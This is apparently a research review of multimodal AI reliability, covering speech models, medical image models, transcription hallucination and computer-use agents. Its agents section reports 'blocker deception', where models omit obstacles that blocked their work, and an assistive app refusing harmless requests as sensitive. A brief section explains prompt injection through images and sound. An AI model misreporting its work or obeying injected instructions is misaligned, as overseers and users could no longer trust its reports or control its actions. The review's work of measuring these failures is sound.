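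Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, used Billa's items with synthetic voices to examine what happens inside two open models. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last and 47–50% when the sound came last. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. When Cho and colleagues disabled the components that mattered most for processing text, Qwen2-Audio followed the sound in 82% of conflicts over adjectives, up from 33%. A rise was likely, because the model then had little besides the sound to use. The experiment shows that the model still had the information from the sound and that the text had been suppressing it.

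They then copied the models' late-layer states for the sound back into earlier layers, which raised the average share of conflicts in which the models followed the sound from 0.35 to 0.46. Cho and colleagues treat 0.5 as the balanced reference. That is a sensible target for removing a bias, but in a task like Billa's, where the model should follow the speaker's words, following them half the time is no better than chance.

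## Speech: whether voice assistants use more than the words

In Billa's test, which paired recordings with wrong transcripts, models made fewer mistakes when a speech recogniser's text replaced the recording, even though a recording contains everything in its transcript and more. How much of that extra information a voice assistant can use depends partly on how its developers connect speech to the language model.

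### Two ways to connect speech to a language model

In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into speech. A direct speech model leaves out the transcript. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, describe two ways of doing this. The model can pass the sound through an encoder and an adapter, much as LLaVA handles images, or turn it into tokens from a fixed codebook, as Chameleon does with images. The second method loses some fine acoustic detail.

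*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cascade's transcript makes errors easier to locate, but each stage adds delay and passes on its mistakes. Some direct models can listen while they speak. One of them, Moshi, has a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds. However, developers find it harder to trace how a direct model reached a decision.

A transcript usually loses tone, hesitation, other voices and background sounds. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, measured this loss for Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. Whisper's transcripts contained none of the added "um"s and repetitions in 150 calls, 1 of 36 second voices, and 2 of 13 background sounds such as alarms. The text changed reliably only when noise covered a word.

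Some of the information lost in a transcript should not affect the answer. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* examines whether speech models can recognise demographic cues in a voice, adapt to them when a user asks, and otherwise avoid stereotyped answers.

### Acoustic surplus

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the acoustic surplus of a task as

$$\Delta I_Y=I(A;Y)-I(T;Y)$$

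Here $A$ is the recording, $T$ its transcript, $Y$ the correct answer and $I$ mutual information in bits. The recogniser computes the transcript from the recording, so the transcript cannot contain information about the answer that the recording lacks. The surplus, which is how much more information about the answer the recording contains than the transcript, is therefore never negative. Partial information decomposition calls this surplus the uniqueness of the recording.

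A recording adds almost no information to its transcript when the task is sorting news reports by topic, because words like "football" or "stocks" identify the topic in any tone of voice. But suppose people say "Oh, great" sincerely half the time and sarcastically the other half. The transcript then gives 0 bits of information about which they mean. If the tone points to the right answer 89% of the time, the recording gives about 0.5 bits that the transcript lacks.

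Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated the surplus for real speech by training some classifiers on recordings and others on transcripts, then subtracting each classifier's loss from the initial uncertainty about the label. For sarcasm in television comedies, the surplus was 0.20 bits out of 1 bit of uncertainty, while the transcript gave only about 0.02. For emotion in podcasts, the surplus was 0.46 bits. For telling whether a sentence was a question, it was 0.38 bits, but the transcript already gave about 0.27 because English word order marks most questions.

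These figures probably overstate what a modern cascade loses. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and received one sentence without the conversation around it. Yadavalli and colleagues also removed question marks, which speech recognisers often include in their transcripts.

### Speech models that behave like cascades

If the surplus is near zero, Billa argues, a direct speech model should give the same answers as a cascade built on the same language model, including the same wrong answers. The language models must match for the comparison to be fair. Qwen2-Audio contains the language model Qwen2-7B. If a researcher compares it with a cascade that uses the newer Qwen2.5-7B, any difference could come from how the systems process sound or from how the two language models reason.

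Billa therefore paired Whisper with the language model inside each of three open speech models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the fourth model in the study, is closed, so Billa compared it with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two systems give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four equally common topics, $p_e$ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.93 means the systems agree on about 95% of items. The last three columns of the table give accuracy in percent.

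| System | Kappa with matched cascade, news topics | News topics | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B (cascade) | – | 85.0 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox | 0.93 | 83.3 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.85 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.85 | 81.5 | 30.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 83.6 | 51.9 | 68.1 |

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In 81% of these cases the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. On commonsense questions, matching the language models raised Ultravox's agreement with the cascade from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.78. For Qwen2-Audio, matching lowered kappa from 0.62 to 0.54 on judging whether a film review was positive. Qwen2-Audio therefore seems to process speech differently from a cascade, though not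 more accurately.

The direct models should have done better than the others on emotion and sarcasm, where audio adds a lot of information to the words, but only Gemini clearly did, and only on sarcasm. On a balanced yes-or-no question, a classifier that is right 60% of the time conveys about 0.03 bits, and one that is right 68% of the time conveys about 0.10, assuming errors are split evenly between the two answers. Yadavalli and colleagues' audio classifier extracted 0.22 bits from the same set of sarcastic clips, though it was trained on the task.

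Billa also looked for the transcript inside the models using the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final word-prediction step to its hidden states, the vectors inside the network. At Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the words this method produced at the sound positions appeared in the true transcript. For a sentence about the House of Commons in April 1992, it produced "the House of Commons in July". Billa then gave this rough text to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model. The copy agreed with Ultravox on news topics (kappa 0.94), which a few keywords are enough to identify, but hardly at all on film reviews (0.14), where one missing "not" can reverse the meaning.

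To test whether the models need this text, Billa deleted the directions in their hidden states that predicted the first word of each recording. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every task in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only four points on news topics, but by 22 on emotion. Guessing on a four-way choice would score about 25%, so the deletion probably stopped the models from giving usable answers at all. The experiment shows that the models need the deleted directions, but it is weaker evidence that they reason from a transcript.

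Pitch and loudness remained partly readable from the hidden states up to the last layer, but deleting them lowered Ultravox's scores by only about three points on emotion and four on sarcasm. The model therefore hardly used the information, even though it was available. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the melody and rhythm of speech in four open models, including the newer Qwen2.5-Omni.

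Background noise hurt the direct models more than the cascades. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, the Qwen2.5 cascade lost 0.5–4.2 points across the tasks where the audio adds little beyond the words, while the direct models lost 3.9–12.7 on film reviews and commonsense questions. On film reviews, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 behind. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied speech probably explains much of this, so cascades with other recognisers may not share the advantage.

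All four speech models belong to an older generation, and the recordings used synthetic voices for the tasks where audio carries little information beyond the words. The study is good evidence that giving a model direct access to sound does not guarantee a different kind of processing, but it is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### From recognising a tone to acting on it

Newer commercial systems often recognise a tone of voice when asked about it, but may not act on it otherwise. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four systems that take in speech and reply in speech: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5-Omni. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four ended the call in all five runs. In another,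 the caller authorised a bank transfer in a frightened voice, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. Yet three of the four reliably detected the distress or fear when asked directly.

When the systems were told not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or pressure, they handled the transfers better, escalating 15 of 20 calls in which the caller sounded frightened. The instruction hardly helped with the crying caller, and they kept that caller on the line in only 1 of 20 runs. The experiment covers three scenarios with synthetic voices and has no baseline for a system that only reads the words.

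### VoxParity and the words-only null test

Mangla's VoxParity, published in September 2026, supplies that baseline on a larger scale. Its 183 scenarios cover 14 sectors, such as healthcare, banking and aviation. Each scenario keeps the caller's words fixed while the sound changes. Except in one control, the change is meant to alter the correct action, which the agent must choose from a menu of software commands.

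| Caller's words | Added sound | Correct action | Action the words suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday | A medical monitor beeping | Put a protective hold on the account | Schedule the disconnection |
| Asks a harbour for a radio check | A faint mayday under the call | Acknowledge the mayday and order radio silence | Continue routine traffic |
| Places a bet on the home side | The voice is a child's | Suspend the bet and check the caller's age | Place the bet |
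| Reads back the name of a new medicine | Noise covering the name | Ask the caller to repeat it | Confirm the medicine |

A program scores each choice, giving 1 for the correct command with the correct details, partial credit for some acceptable alternatives and 0 otherwise. Mangla ran 28 systems, nine of them commercial agents that hold live conversations. The systems' average scores on the 206 calls with a telling sound ranged from 0.07 to 0.57.

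These scores do not show whether a system used the sound, since a better language model could earn more credit from the words alone. The words-only null test removes this advantage. It runs each system on the recordings and on their exact transcripts, then does the same with a cascade that connects Whisper to the text model gpt-oss-120b. With $c$ as the average credit, the result is

$$D=(c_{\text{sound}}-c_{\text{text}})_{\text{system}}-(c_{\text{sound}}-c_{\text{text}})_{\text{cascade}}$$

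The first difference compares the system's own scores with sound and with text, which cancels out its skill with words. The second removes changes that come only from transcription, such as a misheard number. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.57 with sound and about 0.33 with text, so after subtracting the cascade's difference of 0.01, its $D$ was about 0.23. A system passes if its $D$ is above zero by more than chance would explain, after a correction for testing many systems.

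Of the 28 systems, 23 accept text and could be tested, and 11 of those passed. Only one of the seven live conversational agents tested, Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live, passed. The median score across all 28 systems was 0.34, the same as the cascade's. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, $D$ fell by 0.05 from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A system can pass the test without behaving sensibly. Voxtral Small passed mainly because it issued a command in 65% of calls when it received sound but in only 37% when it received text. It chose correctly for every version of the sound in 2% of scenarios, compared with 5% for the cascade and 35% for the best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

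Mangla also compared two opposite mistakes a system could make: carrying out the routine request on a call that needed protection, and taking a protective step on a call with nothing wrong.

| | Routine request carried out when protection was needed | Unneeded protective step |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 systems | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading systems | 34% | 18% |
| The 23 testable systems, given only text | 54% | 13% |
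| Words-only cascade | 58% | 15% |
| Human volunteers | 18% | 21% |

All 28 systems wrongly completed requests more often than they took unneeded steps. This is partly due to the test's design, because the words always point to the routine action on the calls that need protection. Sound helped the 23 systems with both kinds of input, lowering their rate of wrongly completed requests by 12 points without increasing the unneeded steps.

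### Hearing against deciding

After each call, Mangla asked the system a multiple-choice question about what was audible in the recording. The answers help to roughly separate failures to recognise a sound from failures to act on it. Suppose a system recognises 80% of the telling sounds, acts correctly on 60% of those, and acts correctly on 40% of the ones it misses. Its credit is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If it recognised every sound but still acted correctly on only 60%, its credit would rise by 0.04 to 0.60. If it instead acted correctly on every sound it already recognised, its credit would rise by 0.32 to 0.88.

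Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would add 0.04 for the four leading systems, while perfect decisions would add 0.28. Across nearly all the systems, the figures are 0.13 and 0.22, so weaker models have more to gain from better hearing than the leading four do. In the medical monitor case, all four leading systems identified the beeping, but three still scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold.

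The estimate of 0.04 is probably too low. People checked only 62 of the 309 scored clips, and a Gemini model approved the rest, which favours sounds that a model can recognise. On the 39 telling sounds that human listeners had confirmed, the leading systems had a recognition rate of 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the volunteers.

Much of the deciding gap comes from missing rules. On emotional calls, the four leading systems gained 0.33 over the cascade when their instructions covered what to do about the caller's emotional state, and nothing otherwise. When Mangla gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a description of the caller's voice and a written rule for emotional calls that had lacked one, its credit rose from 0.40 to 0.83. This is an upper bound, since the description came from the instructions used to synthesise the voice. It is also debatable whether an agent should refuse a sobbing caller's payment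 without being told to, as Mangla acknowledges.

The kind of emotion mattered too. In 6% of cases involving panic, gasping or similar alarm, the four leading systems recognised the alarm but still followed the words. The figure was 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm. The volunteers showed a similar but smaller difference, so some of the quiet cases may be less clear.

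VoxParity has one author, Mangla, who wrote the test, interpreted the sectors' rules and made all 49 human recordings himself. A single synthetic voice speaks 298 of the 309 scored clips. The human comparison rests on about 20 unpaid volunteers, one of whom gave 23% of the answers. They learned from the game that the caller's voice decides the right move, but they did not see the rules the systems received. Mangla planned only the null test's verdicts as a formal test and chose the other analyses after looking at the data.

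### Frustration in real calls

Recordings of real patients avoid the problem of synthetic voices. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied follow-up calls by a clinical voice agent after eye treatment. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted emotional speech, so a transcript often gave little indication of emotion. Two patients answered "Some of the time" to similar questions, and the annotators judged one frustrated and the other not.

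One study tested whether five models could detect frustration in 714 turns from 30 calls, once from the transcript and once from the sound. Of the 39 frustrated turns that were one word long, each model flagged only three or four from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 from the sound when prompted to attend to the delivery, but only 4 with the general prompt used for the transcript.

However, sound did not reliably improve accuracy across all turns. With the prompt about delivery, the two Gemini 2.5 models were 3.0 percentage points more accurate with sound than with the transcript, with an uncertainty range from −1.0 to 7.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3.5 points, and two small open models lost 8.6 and 10.6. A classifier trained on the sound of these calls matched the best of the five models overall, at 71.6%. But in the 24 calls that the researchers added to their first six, it flagged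 none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns.

The annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation, but the models received each turn alone, so some labels may depend on information the models never had. Michael and colleagues also chose calls likely to contain frustration, and a single annotator labelled the 24 added calls. The study therefore cannot show how often such an agent would miss a frustrated patient in ordinary use.

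## Reliability of multimodal assistants in use

An assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly is still hard to rely on if its users cannot tell which 10% are wrong. A reliable assistant detects when an image or recording is missing or unreadable. It gives the same answer whether the same content arrives as text, an image or speech. It is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It abstains when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

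Consistency matters for refusals as well as for facts. Aloufi and colleagues found that two small audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, refused unsafe requests at different rates depending on whether the request was spoken or typed.

When to abstain depends on the costs. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer about a lesion and −2 for a wrong one. Referring the case to a doctor earns 0.5 if there is no lesion and −0.3 if there is one. If $p$ is the probability of a lesion, the expected points (leaving out a bonus for marking the location) are

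$$\text{present: }3p-2,\qquad \text{absent: }1-3p,\qquad \text{refer: }0.5-0.8p$$

Referral is the best choice when the probability of a lesion, $p$, is between about 0.23 and 0.66. For critical findings, the penalty for a missed lesion rises from 2 points to 4, and the lower limit falls to 0.12. A model can follow this rule only if it is well calibrated. If it estimates $p$ at 0.9 when the true value is 0.6, it will report a lesion when it should refer the case. Gurram and colleagues set these penalties without asking clinicians.

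### Describing pictures for blind and low-vision people

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used GPT-4o to describe their photographs and answer questions about them. Participants kept a diary of their use for two weeks in late 2024 and made 551 entries.

The app's first description of a photograph, limited to one sentence, was free of errors in 92% of entries. The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, it answered 56.6% correctly and 6.4% incompletely but without errors. It gave false information for 22.2%, abstained on 10.8%, and gave no usable reply to the remaining 4%. The most common requests were to read text or graphics, and the app gave false information in response to 34.6% of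 them, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medicine dose.

The app also refused for the wrong reasons. Most of its refusals to read text happened because it treated the content as sensitive, but when text was unreadable, it answered anyway and sounded confident. It refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, yet read another participant's letter aloud, including details of his salary.

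Participants still rated the answers 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. They mostly gave low ratings when they could check an answer straight away. One person asked whether a cheese had blue mould, and the app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people who accepted a recogniser's answers were almost as certain of the wrong ones as of the right ones. People interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) double-checked answers about medicine, but they often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera angle or lighting, which gave them no reason to trust the model less next time.

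GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The participants were also experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes that blind people increasingly use live voice agents such as Gemini Live, and that the few studies of these agents in real situations still find frequent failures.

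### Reading medical images

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. When the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed only 48–54% of their initially correct answers. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its initially correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes had little to do with whether the finding was present. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50–73%.

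Swapping the whole X-ray changes the patient as well as the finding. Gurram and colleagues therefore changed only the lesion. They removed it by inpainting, in which a program fills a region with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, they used the same program to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The evidence sensitivity gap is

$$\text{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

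where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, and so does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. The researchers tested nine commercial models on 219 images with lesions from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. The table shows four of them, along with a small model that the researchers trained. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

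| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Reported a lesion after erasure | Reported a finding on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| MedScope-4B (trained on edited images) | 84.9 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.758 |

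The commercial models differed by less than 6 points in accuracy on images with lesions, but by about 20 points in how often they reported an erased lesion. Cautionary prompts, solved examples and maximum reasoning effort did not solve the problem. In tests of three of these models on 150 cases, the rate of reporting erased lesions stayed between 37% and 66% under every condition.

Some of these reports may have been correct, because erasing a lesion can leave traces of it. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 they judged free of it, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time, and MedScope-4B did so once. The sample is small and the reading is still in progress, but these results suggest that incomplete erasure explains only part of the problem.

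Asadi and colleagues found that earlier models often described images that nobody had supplied. When Gurram and colleagues gave nine models a blank image, none reported a finding and all asked for a better image. The instructions explicitly offered that option, which probably helped. A model that passes this test can still report a lesion that is no longer in the image.

MedScope-4B's advantage did not carry over to unedited images. On 103 pairs of real frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was 0.243, the same as its base model's. A later version also trained on unedited images reached 0.612 at a hospital whose images were not in its training data.

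Agents that work in radiology software are also weakest at finding lesions. In *ABRA* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking findings when the test supplied them, but 0.03 when it had to find them in the scan.

### Transcripts of speech that nobody spoke

Whisper, the speech recogniser in Billa's and Mangla's cascades, transcribes speech with a decoder that works like a language model. When the audio gives little evidence, the decoder tends to produce likely text, much as an assistant can answer a question about a picture from the question's wording alone.

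Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model produced text for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These rates depend on the audio and the settings, and Zolkepli ran Whisper without its fallback settings, which some popular serving software does not support. An earlier study found text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, produced text for 25–29% of noise files.

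Whisper also invents text when transcribing real speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do, so an average over all speakers understates the risk to them.

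Training a speech recogniser to output no text for non-speech audio can make it miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, trained with added non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases in a set of synthetic speech, while the model it was built from recovered 69.8%. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both non-speech audio with empty transcripts and speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%.

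### Operating a computer from screenshots

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and repeats this with each new screenshot until the task is finished. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

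Small errors add up over long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on ScreenSpot-Pro is 93%. If every click succeeded at that rate and no mistake could be undone, a task of ten clicks would succeed only 48% of the time. To reach 72.6% on long tasks, an agent must face mostly easier targets or notice and repair many of its mistakes.

*OS-Omni* (2026) lists typical mistakes of agents that work only from screenshots. They select a neighbouring button or the wrong spreadsheet cell, use an outdated menu, or act before a page has finished loading. They also struggle with tasks that depend on confirming that a file was saved, while people cope well with hidden save states and pop-up windows.

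An assistant that completes a task once may fail it on the next run. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, Kimi K2.6 completed 33.8% of the standard tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 31.6%; both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. When Kimi K2.6 repeated the tasks, the share it solved at least once rose with the number of attempts, but the share it solved every time fell. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would solve 87.5% of tasks at least once in three tries, but only 12.5% all three times. The 12.5% figure matters more to someone who will not check the result.

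An agent abstains by stopping and saying why. *LegacyWorld* (2026) gives agents a command for ending a run when the screen is not as expected. It also compares the state of the computer before and after each run, so the score does not depend on the agent's report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

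### Instructions in images and sound

Images and sound can also contain instructions that the user did not give. A web page in a screenshot may contain text addressed to the model, and a recording may include commands in someone else's voice. An attack that gets the model to follow such instructions is called prompt injection. Multimodal language models are vulnerable because they process the user's request together with the content of the image or recording, and have to learn from training which words to obey.

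Developers report progress, mostly by comparison with earlier models. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, but that its computer-use safety was similar to that of earlier models. These improvements do not make an agent immune, so deployers still have reason to limit which accounts it can use and to require confirmation before payments or deletions.

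### Why the usual safeguards are weak

Medical benchmarks can reward answers that ignore the image, as Asadi and colleagues also found. On Lotfinia and colleagues' questions, a medical language model that received no X-rays scored 55.3%, beating two of the multimodal systems. It scored 91.8% on the part of the test in which every finding was present, where always answering yes would score 100%. Speech benchmarks can also hide failures. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for invented or endlessly repeated text and found it in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube sound. The rate was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but is already cut to the parts with speech.

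Asking a model to explain its answer is of limited help in judging whether the answer is reliable. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of medical image questions in which more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed explanation, most often because the model had misunderstood the image. The models they tested themselves were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked than when it did not, so confidence was no better a guide.

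Users often cannot make up for these weaknesses. A blind person cannot compare a description with the photograph, and someone who reads a transcript without the recording cannot tell an invented sentence from a real one. A doctor can look at the scan, but that takes up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Checks that a deployer can run

A deployer can test for several of these failures without access to the model's internals, by changing the input and comparing the answers.

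| Check | Failure it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image or recording | The model answers as if it still had the input | Misreading of real inputs, and missed changes to a single detail |
| Swap in an input with a different correct answer | The answer stays the same whatever the input contains | Answers that change but are still wrong |
| Swap the form, such as text for a picture of the text | Answers or refusals depend on the form | Mistakes that are the same in both forms |
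| Swap the order of the inputs | The model favours whichever input comes last | A fixed preference for one modality in either order |
| Replace a recording with its transcript | A voice assistant does no better with sound than with words alone | Errors in the transcript, and sounds that the test does not include |

The last check is a simple version of the words-only test in Mangla's VoxParity. All five checks need a baseline, because a model may change its answer even when the input stays the same. The deployer should therefore first run the unchanged inputs several times. Finding rare failures takes many inputs. If a fault affects 1% of recordings, a test of 100 recordings has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance.
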